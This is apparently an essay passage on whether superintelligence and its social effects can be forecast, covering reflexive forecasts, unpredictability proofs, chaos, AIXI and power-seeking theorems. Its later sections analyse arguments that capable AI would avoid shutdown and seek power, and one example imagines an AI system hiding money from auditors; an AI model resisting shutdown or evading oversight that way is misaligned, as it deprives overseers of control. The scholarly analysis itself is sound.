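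The correct forecast also depends on how much people trust it. If they reacted half as strongly as in the first example, losses would be 30 − *F*/4, so the correct forecast would be 24, and publishing 20 would lead to losses of 25. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) makes this a central objection to the 1954 proofs. A correct public forecast may exist, but to find it the forecaster must know the whole model, including how much people will trust the announcement.

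In his own model, the forecaster needs to know less. The model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. This result depends on people revising their expectations after each mistake, so it applies better to daily traffic than to a change that happens once.

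### A forecast that cannot be right

The 1954 result also fails if the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose the industry will lose 15% of its jobs if the government does nothing, but the government will pass a law that cuts the losses to 2% if the published forecast is 10% or more. Then no single published number can be right, however much the forecaster knows, because losses will be 2% after a forecast of 10% or more and 15% after a lower one.

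Laws, bans and emergency measures often work like this, because officials act when a figure passes a threshold. The problem can also arise without an obvious threshold. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of an economy under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved cases, there may be no statistically correct public prediction unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

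One response to this problem is to choose the forecast at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always learn to make randomised forecasts that are right on average, even where a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. In the example, the agency could publish a number just under 10 with probability 8/13 and exactly 10 with probability 5/13. Average losses would then be 15 × 8/13 + 2 × 5/13 = 10, which matches the average forecast. But actual losses would always be 15 or 2, so each forecast would miss by about 5 or 8 points. The method also needs many rounds of forecasting, because the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, and the arrival of superintelligence will not be repeated many times.

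A conditional forecast is more useful here. The agency could announce that the industry will lose 15% of its jobs without the law and 2% with it. That forecast would be correct whether or not the government passed the law, and the government could use it to see how many jobs the law would save. The plain forecast of 15% would turn out wrong if it led the government to pass the law, but it might still do a lot of good by helping to save most of those jobs.

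So reflexivity makes social forecasts harder to score, but not impossible to make. Palacio-Vera points out that when people act on a theory's prediction, a false theory can pass a test and a correct one can fail. If a warning about AI doesn't come true, the warning may have been mistaken, or people may have acted on it.

### Forecasts of AI that steer AI

Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips, helped bring about the progress it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the forecast then became a target. The American semiconductor industry's 1994 roadmap used it as a baseline, which let companies, investors and governments plan for the same dates.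 Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted rate.

In this case, the trouble is that more than one forecast could have proved correct. If the chip industry could have kept to any doubling time between, say, 18 and 30 months, any published figure in that range might have come true. The accuracy of Moore's law is therefore weak evidence that Moore had found a trend that would have continued without his forecast. But no roadmap could have made chips double in density every week, so the forecast succeeded partly because engineers were able to meet it.

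Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI work in a similar way. Optimistic ones attract money and researchers and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Sarma and colleagues' argument is plausible, but they don't measure the size of the effect. Its direction is uncertain too, since a forecast that excites investors may also alarm regulators.

Companies that both forecast AI and build it have an unusual advantage, because they can influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well, which are learning how the world works and steering the world towards the prediction. Perdomo gives an extreme case in which an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who mixes 50% with a number just above it is right on average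 but gets a Brier score of about 0.25 (lower is better), the same as someone who always says 50%. One who announces 0% reduces the event's probability to 1% and gets an average score of 0.01. When forecasters can influence the outcome, a good score may therefore reflect their power more than their understanding.

O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, makes a political version of the charge that forecasts steer the future. In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he calls the warnings of AI executives "politics masked as predictions". He argues that the people who talk most about superintelligence are building it, and that they gain money and authority when others believe them. In his view, their forecasts draw investment and researchers away from other kinds of AI and encourage governments to put off regulation. If the future comes to match the forecast, he argues,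 that will be because the forecast "commanded resources", whether or not it was accurate to begin with. He adds that since at least the middle of the last century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, a timescale that justifies investment while postponing accountability.

Drug companies profit when a trial shows that their drug works, so regulators check the trial. In the same way, an executive's financial interest in a forecast is a good reason to give his word little weight and look for independent evidence, but it doesn't refute the forecast or show whether superintelligence is possible. O'Sullivan's claim about resources does bear on the forecast, but it counts against his scepticism. If talk of superintelligence attracts the money to build it, the talk makes superintelligence more likely, provided that lack of money is the obstacle. The decades of missed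 dates suggest that money was not always enough.

This reply does not undermine his practical proposals. He wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them and citizens' assemblies to decide on uses such as facial recognition, and he says that neither depends on whether AGI arrives.

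## Can a less capable mind predict a more capable one?

The arguments of Popper, MacIntyre and Lucas would matter even if AI never became more capable than people. Vinge's argument depends on AI becoming far more capable, because he thought that people could not foresee a world run by minds far beyond their own. How much this limits forecasters depends on what "beyond" means, since a system can exceed human comprehension in at least four ways.

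### Four ways to be beyond comprehension

A system may act too fast for people to follow in real time. Trading programs buy and sell shares in less time than a person takes to blink, but analysts can reconstruct what happened from the records. Speed makes forecasts go out of date sooner, although it doesn't make the events impossible for people to understand.

A system may also be too large for one person to understand. Probably no engineer has read every line of a big company's software, even if somebody understands each part. People divide the work and rely on summaries, so they can miss effects that come from how the parts combine.

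An AI system may also be opaque. Engineers can inspect every number in a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Better tools might change that. Until then, a forecaster can work from what the system does, much as pollsters predict votes without studying voters' brains.

Finally, a system might use concepts that people cannot acquire, even with unlimited time and help. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. In a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem, Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that property or theory. A monkey, for example, cannot learn what an electron is, even with patient teaching. McGinn saw no reason to exempt human minds, which also evolved, from such limits. He thought that consciousness had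 a natural explanation in the brain, but that people probably could not form the concepts needed to understand it.

The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people are similarly universal in creating explanations, so they can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. A more advanced mind might be faster or remember more, but he thinks people can make up for both with machines. He rejects inferring human limits from those of monkeys because, in his view, monkeys don't create explanations at all.

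Deutsch's case is weakest in the step from running a program to understanding it. With enough lifetimes, a clerk could do every calculation of a strong Go program by hand and never learn why its moves were good. Deutsch could answer that the clerk is free to look for an explanation, but the clerk might not find one. Evidence for McGinn's side is just as hard to find. Nobody can give an example of a concept that people cannot acquire, and if experts failed for decades to explain a machine's method, the method might be opaque but still within human comprehension.

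Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because even if Deutsch is right, the explanation may arrive a century too late to help with a decision, and even if McGinn is right, some prediction may be possible. A dog has no concept of a salary, but it learns that its owner leaves on weekday mornings and comes home in the evening. It can't foresee the change when the owner loses the job, because it predicts from repetition.

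### A proof that superintelligence is unpredictable

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove what Vinge only suggested. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even when we know its goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
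2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Step 3 follows only if the person can predict every decision. Someone who foresees 39 of a chess program's 40 moves may still lose because of the one she missed, so she could be right almost every time without being as good as the program. The proof therefore shows at most that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Many of them might still be easy to predict. For example, a superintelligent surgeon would presumably try to stop a patient's heavy bleeding, as any human surgeon would.

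Step 2 equates predicting a choice with being able to make it. But people can often predict choices they couldn't make themselves. A secretary who has seen the minister's diary can predict tomorrow's meetings without being able to run the ministry. Engineers could also predict the superintelligence's decision by running a copy of it. Yampolskiy could reply that the engineers and the copy together are as smart as the original. That is true, but then his proof covers only people who work without such help.

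Yampolskiy concedes that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He claims only that its accuracy is limited, and that the limit matters most for superintelligence in unfamiliar domains. His proof rules out a guaranteed perfect Brier score of zero on every decision, but forecasters of human affairs have no such guarantee either. The proof doesn't give the best score people could reach, which a social scientist would want to know.

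### Predicting the result without the moves

The proof is also about decisions, while social forecasters mostly want to predict results. In a series of essays in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can often predict what a more capable agent will achieve even when they can't predict what it will do. His example in *Belief in Intelligence* is a ride to the airport with a local friend driving through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the ride started in another part of town. An astronomer predicting where the planets will be has to work forward from where they are now. The passenger doesn't have to work out the route, because the friend will choose whichever turns lead to the airport.

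Yudkowsky makes the same point about chess. Suppose Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, plays a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probability he gives to Kasparov winning. This is also a problem for Yampolskiy's proposed rule of thumb that our surprise at an agent grows in proportion to its lead over us in intelligence. Kasparov's lead over Yudkowsky is bigger than the other grandmaster's, but Yudkowsky predicts both players' moves equally badly.

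The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on this kind of confidence. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect to score 0.5 per game, and a lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.91. A lead of 1,000 points raises it to about 0.997, so the weaker player would expect to score about three points in 1,000 games. Players that far apart seldom meet in serious games, so the 0.997 figure rests mainly on their results against players rated between them. The formula uses only the players' ratings, so a spectator could predict the match score very closely without knowing how the stronger player will open.

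*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI theory website Arbital, uses its title as the name for being unsure what an agent will do but confident about the outcome. Its example compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn a spectator gives a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and she gives each of them 5%, she is well calibrated about both players. Her forecasts of the next move are the same for both, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably seen something she missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

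A reader's comment under *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example of predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. A central bank with an inflation target works somewhat like this. Economists may find it easier to predict inflation three years ahead than the interest rates the bank will set to control it, as long as the bank stays in control.

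### Does society offer what the inference needs?

The passenger knows where his friend wants to go and that his friend drives competently and knows the city. A chess spectator knows that both players want to win, that the contest is confined to the board and, from the ratings, how much stronger one player is. Predicting the outcome in this way requires knowing the goal, the setting and the size of the advantage, and all three are much less clear in society.

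Developers would have some idea of what they had trained a superintelligence to do, but they might have failed to give it the goal they intended, and its owners might not reveal what they were using it for. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, suggested predicting its effects from the values of the people likely to create it. A superintelligence with great power would arrange the world to suit those values, so forecasters could list the few values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and expect the world to settle into one of the matching states. This would greatly narrow the possibilities, but only if the creators succeed in passing on their values and nobody powerful stands in the way.

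Forecasters could also infer a system's goals from its behaviour. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to work out what a mind wants and then how good it is at getting it, and testing both conclusions on new events. A reader objected that almost any behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of some goal unless we first limit the goals we consider. Yudkowsky answered that a guess about goals is justified by predicting events in advance. That is a fair test for a system with a long record, but it is less useful for a new system or one that behaves well while people are watching because it expects them to draw conclusions.

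A more capable agent is harder to predict in society than in chess, because people can't be as sure of the limits on what it might do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a chess novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over. In society, a capable agent might invent a technology, change a law or persuade millions of voters. Some of its strategies might depend on facts that nobody else knows, so people wouldn't recognise them as promising even if they saw them in advance. Yampolskiy quotes a historical argument for expecting this, which is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both were human.

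Another reader of *Optimization* went further and argued that people before the singularity lack the concepts to describe the important features of the world after it. Yudkowsky replied that new knowledge mostly opens new routes to old goals. Candle-makers wanted light in people's homes, and their descendants get it from geothermal power, using parts of nature the candle-makers never suspected. His reply works for results we can already describe, such as lit homes, employment or life expectancy, but not for those we can't yet describe, and a forecaster can't know how many of those there will be.

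Measuring the advantage is difficult too. *Optimization* offers a general measure of how powerfully an agent steers events. Count all the possible outcomes, count those that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, and take:

power in bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

Yudkowsky's measure assigns about 20 bits of optimization power to an agent that achieves a one-in-a-million result. He accepts that nobody can calculate this exactly outside small, formal domains, which excludes economies. Chess ratings come from thousands of results under the same rules, while a superintelligence would presumably have scores on many tests but no record of running countries.

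Even a large advantage in ability matters only where ability decides the result. A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and it would have no better chance than anyone else in a fair lottery. It might also face rivals as capable as itself. The Elo formula gives two equal players an expected score of 0.5 each, whether they are beginners or far better than any human. If several companies or states had superintelligences of similar strength, we couldn't predict which would win from knowing how far they exceeded people.

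The inference should still work in some social settings, such as auctions, where bidders want to buy cheaply, the rules limit what they can do, and past results show who is good at it. If one firm's system had won 95 of the last 100 similar auctions, an observer could reasonably bet on it to win the next. But that forecast covers only who will win. The effects of the firm's success on wages or elections depend on the responses of many other people, who don't share a single goal. Arbital adds that we may be more certain of an agent's methods than of its goals, because the same methods serve many goals. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, requires arguments about rational choice in general.

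### Programs without shortcuts

Yampolskiy cites two further reasons for doubt from computer science. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can always decide correctly whether any given program has a particular property, if the property concerns what the program computes and only some programs have it. To see why, suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program will ever print the word "sell". They could take any other program, suppress everything it prints, and add a final line that prints "sell" once the rest has finished. The checker would then tell them whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

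Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works on all programs. Programmers can still prove things about particular ones, such as that a one-line program that prints "hold" will never print "sell". The theorem also doesn't depend on a gap in ability. It applies to simple programs as well as clever ones, and to any checker that follows an algorithm, so a superintelligence would face the same limit when it examined our software.

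*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains that a system is computationally irreducible if the only way to know its state after *n* steps is to work through all *n* of them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems are irreducible. If society is one of them, an exact forecast of next year would take at least as much calculation as the year itself involves.

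Wolfram studied the question with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some soon produce a fixed or repeating pattern. Others keep producing patterns that look random, and one of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can.

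Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether such systems might be predictable to someone who didn't care about the details. They grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and replaced each block with a single cell. Then they looked for a new rule that would predict the blurred picture correctly from any starting row. If *a* is the starting row, *f* is one step of the original rule, *P* is the blurring and *g* is one step of the new rule, the condition is:

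*P*(*f*^*N*(*a*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*))

Running the original system for *N* steps and then blurring the result must give the same picture as blurring first and running the new rule once.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a way to do this for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, looks random in detail. But merging every three cells into one, which is black only when all three are black, produces aPicture that follows a very simple rule in which solid black areas shrink steadily from their edges. They could not tell whether they had failed on the other 16 rules for a deep reason or because their computers were too slow. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later used a faster search for links between pairs of the 256 rules, with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new links, all with blocks of five or six cells.

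Some writers have drawn large conclusions from this. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system" and infers that a predictive theory may depend simply on finding the right level of description. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) treats irreducibility as a failure to identify the right variables. In its example, air molecules move chaotically, but the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey a short equation.

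The result for rule 110 gives less reason for optimism. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and they call its simple version trivial. The simple version marks a five-cell pattern that rule 110 never produces, so the blurred picture is blank after the first step. As a forecast, it only rules out that pattern. Song and Grochow show that every reduction to a blank picture of this kind depends on a pattern that cannot occur. The other simplified versions of rule 110 kept most of its complexity.

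Irreducible systems can have predictable features, but these may not be the useful ones. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a case where they are useful, a simple model of single-lane traffic. A coarser version of the model tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams without following individual cars, which is enough for most drivers. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page summarises an early paper on language models whose average error on a broad range of text fell predictably as developers made them larger, but whose specific abilities were unexpected. The effects on society depend more on those abilities than on the average error.

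Unlike gas molecules, people and AI systems can also react to forecasts. A superintelligence with an interest in wages could respond to a wage forecast more skillfully than a trade union or a government, so a coarse measure that was predictable when nobody was trying to change it might become unpredictable.

### An agent that defies its predictor

In 1965 Michael Scriven described the extreme case of an agent who wants above all to be unpredictable. The predictor has all the relevant data about this agent, knows the laws that govern his behaviour and has enough computing power to apply them. If the agent has the same data, laws and computing power, he can work out what the predictor will predict and then do something else. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, because the agent can reconstruct it. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is unpredictable in an essential way. In a one-person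 version from Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), someone who could predict their own actions could deliberately violate the prediction.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both sides could finish their calculations. The predictor must work through the agent's reasoning, which includes the agent's attempt to copy the prediction, and the agent must work through the predictor's reasoning, which includes a model of the agent. The more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. Suppose each needs at least one hour more than the other to finish. If the predictor has ten hours and the agent nine, the prediction succeeds. If the hours are reversed, the agent evades prediction. No allotment of hours lets both finish, so Scriven can't simply assume that the agent always copies a completed prediction.

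Lewis and Richardson's reply supports the possibility of prediction when the predictor has more computing power than the agent, but human forecasters would have less than a superintelligence. A superintelligence that knew the forecasters' data and methods could probably reproduce their forecast in moments and still have time to plan around it. A person who wanted to defy a superintelligence's secret forecast, by contrast, couldn't work out what it was, and might do best to toss a coin.

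A superintelligence would still need a motive to defy a forecast. A chess program that knew everyone expected it to win would have no reason to lose, but it would have a reason to avoid an opening that its opponent had predicted and prepared for. Suppose officials forecast that a company's AI system will move money through a certain country, and they station auditors there. A system trying to hide the money will choose another route, even if the forecast was correct when they made it. The broader forecast that it will try to hide the money somewhere is much safer, but officials can't use it to decide where to send the auditors.

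## What can be derived from physics, computation and rational choice?

Some forecasts about superintelligence need no past cases because they follow from physical limits on any system. Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and argue that almost any very capable agent would seek resources and resist shutdown. The claims about physics are much less likely to be wrong than the claims about agents, but they are less informative for social scientists.

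### Limits from physics and complexity

Genewein and colleagues list limits on how fast information can travel, how fast a computer can run, how much information a given space can hold and how much energy computing requires. Most are too remote to constrain a society. Landauer's principle, for instance, sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a data centre drawing one gigawatt could erase at most about 3.6 × 10²⁹ bits a second. A fixed supply of electricity therefore cannot support unlimited computing of the ordinary kind, which erases bits.

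The speed of light constrains society slightly more. A signal needs at least 42 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth, even in a straight line through it. A single central system could not respond to an event there any sooner, so very fast markets would still need local decision-makers. Laws and wages change far too slowly for the delay to matter.

Complexity theory seems more relevant to society, because it concerns how much computing problems such as planning require. A van making a round trip through 60 towns has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes. No computer could check them all, but routing programs can find an excellent route without doing so. Genewein and colleagues note that the limits in complexity theory often describe the worst case, and that in practice good approximate answers can take far less computing. So complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that AI could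 find the perfect plan for an economy, but hardly any reason to doubt that it could find a good one.

The limit with the clearest social consequences is that physical processes run in real time. When computers can't simulate a system precisely enough, nobody can speed up experiments on it, and Genewein and colleagues include economies and societies among such systems. A government that wants to measure how payments to new parents affect their children's earnings at age 30 would have to wait 30 years, even with a superintelligence advising it. The superintelligence might still make a good guess from theory and shorter trials, but we can't derive from this limit how good the guess would be. Building things also takes time and energy, so houses would take longer to build than to design.

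No amount of cleverness can get round exclusions like these. They are most informative when society is fairly close to the limit. For example, people have only 24 hours in a day, so eight billion people have about 7 × 10¹³ hours a year between them. If AI systems made a billion hour-long films a year, the average film could have at most about 70,000 viewings, even if nobody slept or did anything else. That is a forecast about the film business, although it leaves open who would make the films and whether anyone would pay for them. Curing ageing or restoring the climate would change society much more than these films would, but Genewein and colleagues say that their own list doesn't easily settle whether a superintelligence could do either.

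### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this puts a ceiling on any predictor, including one with unlimited memory and computing power. If an error doubles every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for about:

*T* = *d* × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose that errors double every day and that the initial error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate. The error then stays tolerable for about ten days. Measurements a million times more precise would add only about 20 days, and quantum uncertainty rules out the perfect precision that would remove the limit. Weather forecasts behave somewhat like this. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, simulations do worse than guessing from the local historical climate.

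This rules out reliable forecasts of social outcomes that depend on the weather on a particular day years ahead, such as whether a storm will ruin a certain harvest. Forecasting the average harvest may still be possible, because the statistics of a simple chaotic system can be stable even when its details are unpredictable. In more complicated systems, even the statistics may change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson say that individual neurons can behave chaotically, but whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic is an open question. An economy is even harder to classify because its rules change as people learn.

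Heninger and Johnson suggest that unpredictable people might be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Several readers of their post replied that an agent can control what it can't predict. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, so she doesn't have to predict its path through the more chaotic parts of the table. Similarly, a company might not know what a customer will want next March, but it can send her a new offer every week and learn from her replies. This works only while the company can reach her. Chaos therefore limits long-range prediction much more than it limits power, so a forecaster can't infer from chaos that people would keep control of their affairs.

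### The best possible learner

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, sets another upper bound. It starts without knowing what world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could generate. It gives simpler worlds more weight, halving a world's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. It rules out or downgrades worlds that fit its observations badly and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time.

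Two invented hypotheses fit all the observations so far. One is that the sun rises every day, and the other is that it rises every day until 2100 and then stops. If the second needs a program 20 bits longer, AIXI gives the first about a million times (2²⁰) as much weight. It would still revise these weights if the sun failed to rise.

Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent can earn a higher average reward than AIXI across all computable worlds, weighted in this way. Its method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average. So no agent can learn more than AIXI from the same evidence in every kind of world. Even AIXI would need evidence, so a superintelligence with no information about a village could not reliably name its next mayor.

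But the bound is an average over all computable worlds, so a more specialised system could do better in ours. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can perform its calculations. AIXI also considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so in the original theory it can't represent a world that contains itself or other agents like it. That excludes the situation a social scientist would most want to understand, in which several such agents deal with one another. A recent extension addresses this gap.

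AIXI also takes its reward as given. The theory describes how to pursue a goal, but it can't be used to predict which goal a company or government would choose. Bostrom's proposal to forecast from the creators' values is an attempt to fill that gap. He called the states that best satisfy those values "attractors". How much we could forecast this way depends on the values. "Make as many happy people as possible" implies a fairly specific world, but "Let people govern themselves" specifies a procedure, so a forecaster would still have to predict what people would decide.

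### What most agents would want

The instrumental convergence argument is meant to predict some of a system's behaviour even if nobody knows its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward the main idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom argued that a system of any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, but that certain means help with a wide range of goals: staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π can calculate more of them with more computers, and cannot calculate any if someone switches it off. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these means.

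Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three claims in discussions of this argument, each stronger than the one before:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents would try to get power.
- Many agents would try to get so much power that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply the second. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him do many things, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. The third claim also depends on how far a system would go to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems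 with states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, because they may care at least somewhat about the welfare of foreigners.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For instance, an extra pound slightly raises someone's chance of buying a house one day, but she may have almost no reason to earn that pound.

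### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Their model has a finite number of states, such as the positions in a video game. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent chooses actions that bring the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over many possible reward functions:

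Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward obtainable from *s* onwards. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

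Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and the average reward there is ½, so its power is ½. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will choose the better one. The larger of two such numbers averages ⅔, so this agent's power is ⅔.

The theorem compares reward functions by shuffling the same rewards among the states. For example, suppose an agent cares about its long-run average reward and can end up in one of three states, "off", A or B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be arranged among these states in six ways. "Off" has the highest reward in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. With 99 states besides "off", shutdown would be best in only one arrangement in 100. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues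 illustrate it with the game Pac-Man, where staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. An agent in that game would usually do best to stay alive even if its reward were unrelated to the normal score.

The proof assumes that the agent is optimal and knows which state it is in, and that one set of options contains a copy of the other, differing only in the states involved. The count also gives every arrangement equal weight, although developers are much more likely to choose some reward functions than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone.

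Later work relaxed the first assumption. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many non-optimal ways of making decisions, provided that changing the system's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that, for most settings of the reward, trained systems will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

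### Does the count tell us anything?

Thorstad has two main objections to counting reward functions. The first uses a thought experiment in which developers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network that the agent can never leave, made up of harmless states such as counting sheep or counting goats. If Dreamland has 98 states and there are only two outside it, the best state is in Dreamland in 98 of every 100 arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should then go there voluntarily, and developers would have an easy way to make them safe.

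A defender could answer that a sensible agent would see no important difference between counting sheep and counting goats. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but points out that it gives up the original argument. If 98 dream states may count as one, we can't learn much about an agent from the number of states. I think he is right about the mathematics, but defenders can still argue that real-world outcomes, unlike dream states, differ in ways that goals are likely to depend on, such as how much money a firm makes. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the goals developers actually give their systems, and the theorem can't establish it.

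Thorstad's second objection is that a shuffled reward function may not be a realistic possibility. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more likely to choose a crime. Training could likewise make some goals far more probable than others. But it might favour the wrong ones, because developers reward what they can measure. Few randomly chosen goals would give a system a reason to acquire resources, but being rewarded for profit over several years would.

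### Agents with random desires

Gallow accepts many of Bostrom's assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. For any two acts, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. When she has more than two options or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases in her likely choices.

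Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many situations she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. She also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. For example, suppose she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others, and cares only about which prize she gets. There is a 20% chance that she likes today's prize best, so there is an 80% chance that she waits.

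This last bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow doesn't think it amounts to self-preservation. In his example, Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if she survives. Playing makes further choices possible, so a Sia who decides on a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play. He also points out that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

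Gallow and Turner's group differ partly because they let an agent care about different things. In the group's theorem, rewards belong to states of the environment. Gallow's Sia can also care about which act she performs, so she might prefer to keep calculating π rather than stop to seize more computers. Allowing this is reasonable if her desires could be anything, and it weakens the case for convergence. But companies don't pick goals at random. They want systems that finish long and difficult jobs, and having more money and staying in operation help with many such jobs. Assuming random desires may therefore understate the tendency to seek these things in systems that people would pay for, while careful training may reduce it.

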